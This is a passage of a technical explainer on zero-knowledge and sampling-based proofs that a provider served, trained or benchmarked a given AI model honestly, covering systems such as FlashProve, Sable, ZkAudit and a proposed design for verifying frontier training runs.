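The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 455 + 870 = 1,325. Then it picks a random t, say 5, and computes g(5) = 3,850. The prover now has to show that a(5) × b(5) = 3,850, where the true values are a(5) = 22 and b(5) = 175.

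The number 22 is a weighted sum of the entries of A, since 1×(−4) + 2×5 + 3×(−8) + 4×10 = 22, and the verifier can compute the weights −4, 5, −8 and 10 from q and t. The prover opens its commitment to show that this weighted sum of the committed entries is 22. It does the same for the 175 from B and the 1,325 from C.

A prover who claimed 1,326 would have to send a different polynomial, because the true g does not add up to that number. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of t, so a random t chosen from billions of values would almost certainly expose the false one.

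For larger matrices, the prover repeats this step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, and the verifier handles only a few numbers per round. The prover works through the layers from the answer back to the question, linking them by ending each layer's proof with a claim about the output of the layer before.

In practice the verifier is not present while the prover works. The prover derives r, q and t by hashing everything it has fixed, so any change to C changes r. A dishonest prover can still try many false versions and hope for a lucky r, so the chance of success on each attempt has to be far below one in two billion. Sable therefore draws its random values from a much larger set of about 2^124 numbers, and its overall chance of accepting a false claim is about 2^−103.

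Each proof reveals values, such as 22, that give away a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system hides these values with random masks. Sable does not do this yet, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would leak a model's secret weights.

### Proving non-linear functions with tables

Replacing negative numbers with zero is easy to compute but awkward to write as additions and multiplications, and functions with exponentials are even more awkward. The prover therefore uses a table of all valid input–output pairs. For 8-bit inputs, the table has 256 rows, with entries such as (−5, 0) and (7, 7). The prover must then show that every pair in its calculation appears in the table.

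Sable uses a method called LogUp. It compresses each pair into a single number and picks a random number α. Then it proves this equation:

Σ 1/(α − v_i) = Σ m_j/(α − t_j)

Here v_i are the pairs that the model used, t_j are the rows of the table, and m_j is the number of times the model used row j. Suppose the table contains the numbers 3 and 5, the model used 3 twice and 5 once, and α is 10. Both sides then equal 2/7 + 1/5. If the prover had included a 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain an extra 1/6 that no row on the right could match.

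Wrap-around matters here too, because if a prover used the same false pair exactly p times, the extra terms would add up to a multiple of p, which counts as zero. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 7×10^11 lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime p, so this fraud is arithmetically possible. Sable prevents it by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, about half of p.

### How the cost of proving has fallen

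Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much longer than running a model. The fastest parts of an AI chip are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but provers run almost entirely on its slower integer units. The prover also has to process every intermediate value, and committing to those values requires encoding and hashing all of them. In one measurement, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Sable commits to more than 2,000 times as many numbers for a long text.

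In 2024, zkLLM proved one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. One pass is enough to process an existing text, but generating text takes far longer if the prover has to prove a new pass for each token. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, or nearly 17 minutes per token.

In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues used a much smaller model, GPT-2, and took 21.8 seconds to prove each inference on a server without graphics processors. DeepProve avoids the repeated passes by proving a whole generated text at once. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it could prove 53 to 77 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze notes that the company calls these alpha results, limits texts to about 16,000 tokens and does not name its proof system.

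| System | Model | Proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 seconds per inference | Server CPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 2.9 tokens per second | Server CPU |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 to 77 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |
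| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token text | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

The systems differ in security level, precision and text length, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also requires less computation than its size suggests, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 16 to 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

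Auditors should check the dates of older assessments, since even reviews from the middle of 2026 predate FlashProve. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described proofs as thousands of times slower than inference and infeasible for large models. VerInf, an earlier prover, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve runs at 110 tokens per second, so it needs about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

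### What FlashProve costs to use

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and published the code on 2 November 2026. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment, then a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop is enough.

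The weights commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. The provider then has to make a new one, because every proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. A provider with a million requests a day would have to make a new commitment about every 16 days and add it to M's record each time.

Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU on average and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with vLLM, widely used software for running models, on eight H100s. The ratio rises with load because a busy server spends less GPU time on each token. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline is the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. A server takes longer to write a token than to read one, so the overhead would be smaller for a long written reply.

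If M's provider could prove a million requests of 1,024 tokens a day at FlashProve's speed, it would need about 108 H100s running continuously. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, they would cost around $6,500 a day, or 0.65 cents per request. Proving only a random sample of requests would reduce the cost in proportion to the sample's size.

Customers would also have to wait for the proof after receiving an answer. FlashProve reaches its top speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for proving a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. These delays are acceptable for an audit but not for a decision the customer has to make at once.

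Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, much less than a real conversation, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Someone who measures how long the prover takes might also learn something about the weights, and this version does not protect against that.

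By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far, so a provider would need 200 proofs to authenticate a 200-token answer. An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply, but under a looser rule. It is no slower, because one pass over the text already produces the model's predictions at every position.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
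| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Part of the reply it covers | One token, or all tokens under a looser rule | Every token and the point where the reply stops |
| Random choice of tokens | Not covered | Covered |
| Proof size | About 19 MB per request | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |

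Sable can prove random choices because it derives them from a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot retry until it gets an answer it prefers. Sable also proves that the provider followed the rule for ending a reply. Solberg notes that with FlashProve, a provider can cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. M's provider could use neither system as it stands, because its weights are secret and its customers hold long conversations. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services, and the FlashProve repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact.

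### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic also published mathematical proofs that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an error in the reasoning would show up. This matters because Anthropic's model Claude helped to optimise the system.

The release contains a prover and two verifiers. Lean guarantees that the slower verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. An auditor could use the C++ verifier for routine work and run a disputed proof through the Lean verifier.

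The prover has no formal guarantee either. This doesn't affect soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims from any prover, however faulty or dishonest. But secrecy depends on the prover's code applying the random masks correctly. If it doesn't, the proofs could reveal the weights while still passing the customer's check. This risk falls on the provider, who should have the prover reviewed before using it on a secret model.

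People also have to read the theorem statements. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so people have to compare them by hand. The theorems also cannot show that a given commitment belongs to M. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for it, because a provider that swapped the model could hand out a commitment that matches the substitute. A signed and logged record from release day would serve this purpose if it lists the commitment.

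### The integer model and the model that customers use

Most providers serve floating-point models, which have no single correct output because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order can change with the number of customers they are serving. Once a rounding difference changes one token, every later token can change too.

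The integer model always gives the same output for a given input, but that output often differs from the floating-point model's. On two sets of text, the top-ranked token from FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit floating-point model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If each position had an independent 6.8 per cent chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

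Anthropic's researchers tested this on 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider that served M with such software could therefore prove almost none of its replies if an auditor later asked for exact proofs, even though it had used M every time. A missing proof is not evidence that the provider swapped the model.

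*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) partly solves the problem by showing that the differences come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the graphics processor. A regulator with the weights could then rerun a disputed floating-point answer and expect an exact match, but this check would not be available to a customer without the weights.

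### Serving the integer model

The provider can remove the mismatch by giving customers the integer model's answers. Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit floating-point original. The integer model scored 81.8 per cent against the original's 83.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and 88.0 against 88.6 per cent on school mathematics problems. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher than the original's, while that of an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version was only 0.7 per cent higher.

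About a third of the loss came from rounding to 8 bits two sets of values in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Keeping 12 bits would recover that third but add an estimated 30 per cent to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent for 16,384.

The integer model can also be slower. It wrote tokens as fast as the 8-bit version for a single customer, but with 32 requests at once it reached 79 per cent of that version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

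Like any quantized copy, the integer version would need its own scores in M's record. Customers who want the best answers would probably prefer the original, so the provider might offer the integer version only to those who need evidence, such as hospitals or insurers.

### The looser scoring rule

FlashProve has an optional setting for replies from ordinary floating-point software. The prover runs the integer model over the finished text and compares each token with that model's ranking. The setting accepts tokens that are not the top choice if the deviations stay within limits the user sets.

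The proof then shows only that the text is likely under M, not that M wrote it. A provider could answer the customer with a cheaper model and later run M over the reply to make the proof. Much of any text is predictable, so the two models often choose the same token, and where they differ, the cheaper model's choice may still rank high on M's list. The reply passes if enough of its tokens rank high.

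Someone who tampers with the reply can exploit the same gap. Changing "is" to "isn't" alters one or two tokens, and a rule that tolerates deviations at 7 per cent of positions would allow 14 in a 200-token answer.

The matching rule matters most when an auditor chooses which answers to check after the provider has given them. Under exact matching, a provider that had served a cheaper model would fail the check unless the two models happened to write the same text. Under the looser rule, it could serve the cheaper model to everyone and run M only on the answers the auditor picked.

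Before relying on this setting, an auditor should measure the pass rates for honest replies and for replies from likely substitutes, such as a smaller model from the same family, an 8-bit copy or the previous release. The previous release may be the hardest to rule out, as it was for the statistical test in *API-TAIL*.

### Proving the floating-point run itself

Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer model altogether in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name. The provider runs its normal floating-point software, which records the intermediate values of each block of the calculation. The provider commits to these records, and the proof system then picks blocks at random. For each one, the prover shows that the recorded output matches what the recorded input should give, within the rounding error the hardware could cause. Errors do not build up from block to block because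 each check starts from the recorded input. The commitment also covers the provider's hidden instructions and its rule for random choices, so a customer can check both without seeing them.

Song also identifies a leak that exact proofs of an integer model can cause. An honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof because the two versions of the model disagree. Each failure reveals something about the hidden calculation, and an outsider could learn from the pattern after enough requests. In tests on five models, FlashProve-Next did not wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows.

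Because the proof tests only some of the blocks, it can miss small frauds. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof tests k random blocks, the chance of missing the fraud is (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2^−105, so a provider would almost certainly fail even with 2^64 attempts. The system makes 105 tests in each of three groups, 315 in total. To catch a provider that falsified only a tenth of the work with the same reliability, it would need 2,073 tests, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

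The default threshold is 0.5. Song defends it by arguing that the common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the work. But a provider that kept both models running could generate 49 per cent of the tokens in every reply with the cheaper one and still pass every check.

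## Proving how a model was trained or how it scored

A proof of inference shows that M's weights produced an answer, but not where those weights came from. M's record also includes the claims that training took 8×10^24 operations and that the model scored 0.912 on a public test. Researchers use the phrase "proof of training" for several claims, and one of those that take the least computation to prove does not concern the training run.

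| Claim | What a valid proof tells the auditor | Calculations to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Every step took place | The declared procedure, run on the committed data, gives M's weights | Every training step |
| The sampled steps took place | The steps the auditor picked were correct, so widespread cheating is unlikely | A selection of steps |
| The finished model meets an objective | M's weights reach a stated result on text the auditor chose | A forward pass over each text |
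| The model earned a score | M's weights score 0.912 on a committed test file | M's answer to every question |

### What makes training harder to prove

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples in a forward pass. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, and an optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. Sumcheck and lookups, which are used to prove inference, also work for training, but there is much more to prove. Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for its input and one for its weights.

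The optimiser has a memory of its own. AdamW, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_{t+1} = β₁·m_t + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_{t+1} = β₂·v_t + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

Here β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers slightly below 1. The optimiser then moves each weight roughly in proportion to m/√v. A model with 70 billion weights therefore has another 140 billion numbers that change at every step. The proof must show that each step began with the averages the previous step ended with. Otherwise a prover could choose m freely and move the weights anywhere while still satisfying every equation.

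Training also changes the weights, so a provider can't commit to them once and reuse the commitment, as it can when proving a model's answers. FlashProve took about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a new commitment for each of 100,000 training steps would take more than seven years.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and the order of the data. The claim has to fix how the provider generates them, because otherwise the provider could retry until it got a result it preferred. Large runs add up gradients from thousands of GPUs, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A rounding difference in training carries over into every later step, whereas one in inference can spoil a single answer.

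### Proving every step

The claim that every step took place has a short formal statement. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, uses a relation of this kind:

c_D = Commit(D; ρ_D), c_W = Commit(W; ρ_W) and W = Train(D)

The dataset D and the finished model W are private, and the two commitments are public. The training program Train is also public, because the verifier has to know what the provider claims to have run. Balan and colleagues point out that such proofs therefore do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret.

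For neural networks, the prover usually proves Train one step at a time. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, the system that lets an auditor query committed data. The trainer commits to every example and uses a public source of random numbers to fix the training order. It then proves each batch in turn and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds.

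ZkAudit needs finer arithmetic than a proof of inference does, because training changes the weights by tiny amounts. If a gradient is 0.3 and the learning rate, which scales each update, is 0.01, the weight should change by 0.003. If the provider stores numbers as whole hundredths, this change rounds to zero and the model can't learn from it. If the provider stores them as multiples of 1/4,096, the change rounds to 12 units.

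Rounding down at every division also causes damage, so Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest whole number. To prove that b is a/c rounded in this way, the prover shows that:

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 7 and c = 4, the left side is 18, which gives b = 2 and r = 2. The exact quotient is 1.75, and rounding down would have given 1. Rounding to the nearest integer instead improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent in tests. Greater precision makes proving slower, however. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at a scale eight times finer.

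ZkAudit's total cost was as low as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The proofs reveal the model's architecture, and they do not detect data tampering that occurs before the trainer commits to the data.

Kaizen, another 2024 system, proves full training steps for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step. Kaizen combines the proofs of successive steps into a 1.63 MB file, which the verifier can check in 130 milliseconds.

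Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so researchers have turned to fine-tuning with LoRA, the add-on-matrix method mentioned earlier. LoRA freezes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million weights, and adds the product of two thin matrices. If each thin matrix is eight wide, together they hold 65,536 numbers. The optimiser then has 256 times fewer values to track, and the commitment to the frozen weights stays valid.

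Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA training steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using a system called *zkLoRA* that they later renamed VeriLoRA. Each step used a single training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than 4 seconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a step with 64 examples would take about 2 to 4.5 hours to prove, excluding the commitments.

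The system by Akgül and colleagues, whose data quotas were described earlier, can combine thousands of proofs, one for each training step, into a single proof. Each step's proof includes a digest of the model before the step and another after it, and a commitment to the optimiser's averages links the steps in the same way. For each pair of neighbouring proofs, the prover makes a new proof that it has checked both and that the first one's closing digest equals the second one's opening digest. Each round halves the number of proofs, so 1,024 steps need ten rounds. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB.

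| System | Model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 48 to 328 seconds for one image |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 122 to 249 seconds for one example, plus commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Size not reported, LoRA only | 17 to 31 seconds |

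The last row cannot be compared with the others without the size of the base model, although it looks best. A proof of fine-tuning also takes the base model as given, so it would show nothing about the 8×10^24 operations used to train M.

### Checking a sample of steps

A verifier can reduce the work by checking only some steps. In proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this kind, the trainer records the order of the data and saves the weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end. The scheme uses no cryptographic proofs of the arithmetic.

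The match cannot be exact because different hardware rounds differently, so the check must allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit. Someone who has stolen a finished model could invent a series of saved copies that moves gradually from random weights to the stolen ones. If the copies are close enough together, each replay may end within the tolerance even though no training took place. Akgül and colleagues also cite later research on trainers who keep partial logs or pick the saved copies that suit them, and they conclude that a trainer should commit to its data and procedure before it starts. Xia and colleagues class the scheme's assurance as statistical. The verifier also needs the weights and the data, so M's provider could not use the scheme with outsiders.

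*OVIG* follows the advice to commit first. The published task fixes the starting model, the data, the number of steps and the training rule, including the optimiser, batch size and stopping condition. Both the provider and the committee that replays the training can then work out which examples belong in each batch, so the provider cannot choose a convenient batch afterwards.

Other systems also sample training steps but check them with a zero-knowledge proof instead of replaying them. In VeriML, the provider commits to intermediate states during training and later proves that randomly chosen steps were computed correctly. According to Liao and colleagues, VeriML covers only linear models and shallow networks.

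### A design for the largest runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to apply sampling to pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The paper cites an earlier estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, so proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Nobody has built the proposed system, and most of the paper's figures are estimates.

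1. Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers a specification of the run, the Merkle root of the data and the root of the starting weights. The specification lists every layer, the number formats, the optimiser, the order of the data and the messages that the machines exchange.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
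3. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the roots in a hash chain. A separate device on the network hashes the messages between machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, then reveals a secret random number to which it committed before the run. This number determines which steps, layers and values the trainer must prove.
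5. The trainer reloads its stored weights, repeats the chosen calculations and proves that the results match both the published roots and the network device's record.

The order of events in step 4 is essential because a trainer who knew the random number earlier could put its false steps where nobody would check.

The auditor sees only a hash of the specification, so the architecture stays hidden, unlike in ZkAudit. The verifier's program is public, works for any model, and reads the specification as a private input.

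### Proving the arithmetic that the chips did

Most of the systems described so far prove computations on a whole-number version of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show what the GPUs actually did. Their proof program would split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded according to the standard rules. They estimate that this would take about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

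This choice rules out the random-vector test for matrix products, in which the verifier compares C·r with A·(B·r). The two sides add numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding can make them differ even when C is correct. The auditor instead picks individual entries of C at random, and the trainer proves each one in full. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 picks miss them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same number of picks will miss every wrong entry more than 99 per cent of the time.

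Sampling entries cuts the proof of one training step of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model, by a factor of roughly 100,000. The proof would still occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost around $14,000, so the trainer would mostly prove small pieces. Proving one matrix product would take about 20 seconds on the same GPUs and cost $12.

The trainer must also be able to repeat a step and get the same bits, which means forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one eight-GPU machine, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, for a total of roughly 2 to 10 per cent. Challenges would add about a third of a per cent.

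The trainer's storage limits how long after a training step an auditor can still ask about it. One copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up about 810 GB, so saving them after each of 100 steps takes 81 TB, which a large cluster can hold. Saving them for 100,000 steps would take 81 PB. At one step per second, 100 steps cover less than two minutes, so in practice the trainer would have to save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps in between exactly.

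### Why the auditor needs an outside witness

The network device in this design solves a problem that hashing by the trainer cannot. Suppose a tiny model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 and gets 6. The trainer commits to all three numbers, and the auditor asks for a proof. The proof succeeds because 3 × 2 is 6, but it would also succeed if the trainer had made up the 3, done the multiplication on a laptop and never trained anything.

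The record of a large run consists of a huge number of such sums. If they all agree, the auditor knows that somebody did the arithmetic at some point, but not whether the provider's cluster did it during the stated run or what else the cluster was doing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call computations invented for the record "phantom computations".

Inventing a consistent record of a large training run from nothing takes a lot of computation. Leaving out part of a real run, the trick with starting weights described earlier, takes much less. M's provider could carry out the first 2.2×10^25 operations in secret and still pass every challenge about the remaining 8×10^24.

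With the device in place, the trainer no longer controls all the evidence. When one machine sends the 6 to another, the device hashes the message as it passes. The trainer must later prove that the same 6 appears at the right position in both its own record and the device's. If the run never took place, the device's record has no matching message. If the device was on the cluster from the beginning, it would also have recorded the traffic from the undeclared 2.2×10^25 operations.

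Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two versions. In the stronger one, the auditor installs its own passive device on the network cables. In the other, programmable network cards in the trainer's machines hash the traffic and sign the result. The cards are easier to deploy, but a well-resourced trainer might tamper with their software or supply chain.

Neither version captures the traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which uses a separate link. Each also monitors only the cluster where it is installed, so the auditor needs another way to learn about the provider's other data centres. The security analysis does not cover a trainer who colludes with the device's operator.

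Matching the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the trainer's record is also hard in practice, because the software that moves data between GPUs has no stable, public format for its messages, and some messages contain partial sums that belong to no single array. Until somebody sets a standard format, nobody can do it reliably.

### Catching a false compute figure

The design lets the trainer commit to a limit before the run, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Each step proof then includes a running total:

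F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ 10^25

The specification determines F_step, the number of operations in one step. If M's run has 100,000 steps of 8×10^19 operations each, the limit allows 125,000 steps, and the trainer cannot produce a valid proof for any step after the 125,000th.

A provider that wants to understate its compute has to hide a larger model, more data or more steps. A wider model has more weights than the specification allows, so the positions in the Merkle tree do not match, and opening one weight can reveal the difference. Extra layers produce gradients and network traffic that do not fit the declared depth. Extra steps produce extra messages, which the auditor can count.

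If the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to, only a fraction 1/α of its steps use committed examples. An auditor who opens the inputs of Q random steps catches the trainer with probability 1 − α^−Q. If undeclared data accounted for all of the excess in M's real compute of 3×10^25, α would be 3.75, and opening four steps would catch the trainer 99.5 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of checking a compute limit at $15,000 to $25,000.

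More general claims about a run are harder to check. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps misses all of them with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample finds it 1 per cent of the time. A thousand full-step proofs would also cost about $14 million. The $326,000 estimate for a typical run includes only ten full-step proofs and relies on thousands of small ones. An auditor who reads the 2 to 10 per cent figure should therefore ask what kind of cheating the budget would detect.

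### What the estimates leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. Their estimate depends on coordinated work on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating point, which nobody has demonstrated for a language model. Their first target is a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force a redesign.

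The estimates are also uncertain because they assume that one GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which may be optimistic. The true number of constraints per multiplication could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Large runs usually split single matrix products across the GPUs in a machine. This needs a kind of addition that current software can do in a fixed order only by giving up 64 to 89 per cent of its bandwidth.

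Honest trainers could also fail a challenge, because chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. A run the size of Llama 3.1's might contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors, and the auditor has no established way to tell them from deliberate changes.

The design covers only dense models, in which every weight takes part in every answer. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after pre-training and runs spread over several data centres, all of which are common among the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as later extensions. Their security analysis also does not show that the starting weights were random, so a trainer could still begin from a model trained elsewhere. If M went through reinforcement learning before release, a proof of its pre-training would stop at an earlier version of the weights.

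### Proving what the finished model can do

An auditor who cares more about the result than the process doesn't need to check the training run. In zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, the auditor first chooses an objective and the range of results it will accept. The trainer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts after that, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the trainer proves that it correctly computed a single forward pass over each text and the value of the objective.

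The default objective is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three words that actually follow, the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8), or about 2.30. The average per word is 0.77.

A model's loss on text about a subject can show whether the model was adapted to that subject. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who accepted values up to 1.1 on new biomedical text would have passed the adapted model and failed the original.

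The auditor can choose other objectives without changing the rest of the proof. For example, the auditor could compare the loss on texts about two groups of people to test for unequal treatment. An unusually low loss on one passage of a book suggests that the model memorized it. But this is weak evidence that the book was in the training data, because a model may also predict a passage well if the passage is full of common phrases or quoted in other texts.

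Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with a text of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights, which the trainer does only once, took another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

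The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run, because the relation contains no training data, backward pass or optimiser. A company that had copied its weights from a competitor could produce the same proof. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title could mislead a regulator who reads only that. M's provider could use such a proof to show that M is good at medicine, but not that training took 8×10^24 operations.

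### Proving a benchmark score

The accuracy figure in M's record calls for a similar proof with a fixed test. The public values are the weights commitment c_W, the Merkle root of the test file and the score. For n questions x_i with correct answers a_i, the relation is:

c_W = Commit(W; ρ), y_i = F(W, x_i) for every i from 1 to n, and (1/n) Σ mark(y_i, a_i) = 0.912

The function mark gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a test of 1,000 questions, M must get 912 right. The relation must include the number of questions and each question's position in the file, because otherwise the provider could leave out questions that M got wrong. If the provider is willing to reveal the answers, it can make a separate proof for each one and let the verifier add up the marks.

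In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues built a tool that takes a model in ONNX, a common file format, and produces a certificate proving its test results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the tool worked on several kinds of small network, the largest with about 250,000 parameters.

The provers released since then make much larger tests practical. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, which is what FlashProve covers by default. At its top speed of 110 tokens per second, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 GPU and cost less than $7 at the rental price used earlier. Tests that require long written solutions would exceed its limit. Sable can handle longer texts but does not hide the weights.

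Both systems prove the score of the whole-number version of the model, so a provider that serves the original would have to report the scores of both versions.

The grading method can increase the computation needed for the proof. Checking a multiple-choice answer is trivial, but many tests use a second AI model to grade written answers. The proof must then also cover the grader's computation, and the record needs a commitment to the grader's weights. If people grade the answers, the provider can prove only that M wrote them.

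A provider could also repeat the test and prove only its best run. With Sable, an auditor can prevent this by supplying the model's random seed after the provider has committed to the weights.

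## Checking a computation proof before relying on it

When a verifier program accepts a proof, a specific claim has passed a specific check. Whether to rely on the result depends on what the claim was and whether the software could have accepted a false one. Suppose a firm builds a diagnostic tool for hospitals on M, and M's provider sends the firm an answer with a proof of inference. The firm, or an auditor acting for it, has eight things to check.

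| Check | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| Relation | A readable statement of the exact calculation, and the source code that encodes it |
| Weights commitment | The value c_W in the proof, identical to the one in M's signed and logged record |
| Approval | A signature on c_W from whoever tested the model |
| Public inputs | Its own copy of the question and answer, and the published commitments to the provider's instructions and settings |
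| Verification key and setup | The key, a way to rebuild it from the source code, and a record of any secret setup |
| Security level | The number of bits, and how many of them depend on unproved assumptions |
| Verifier program | The version number and its known flaws |
| Freshness | A random number that the firm chose for this request |

### What the relation leaves out

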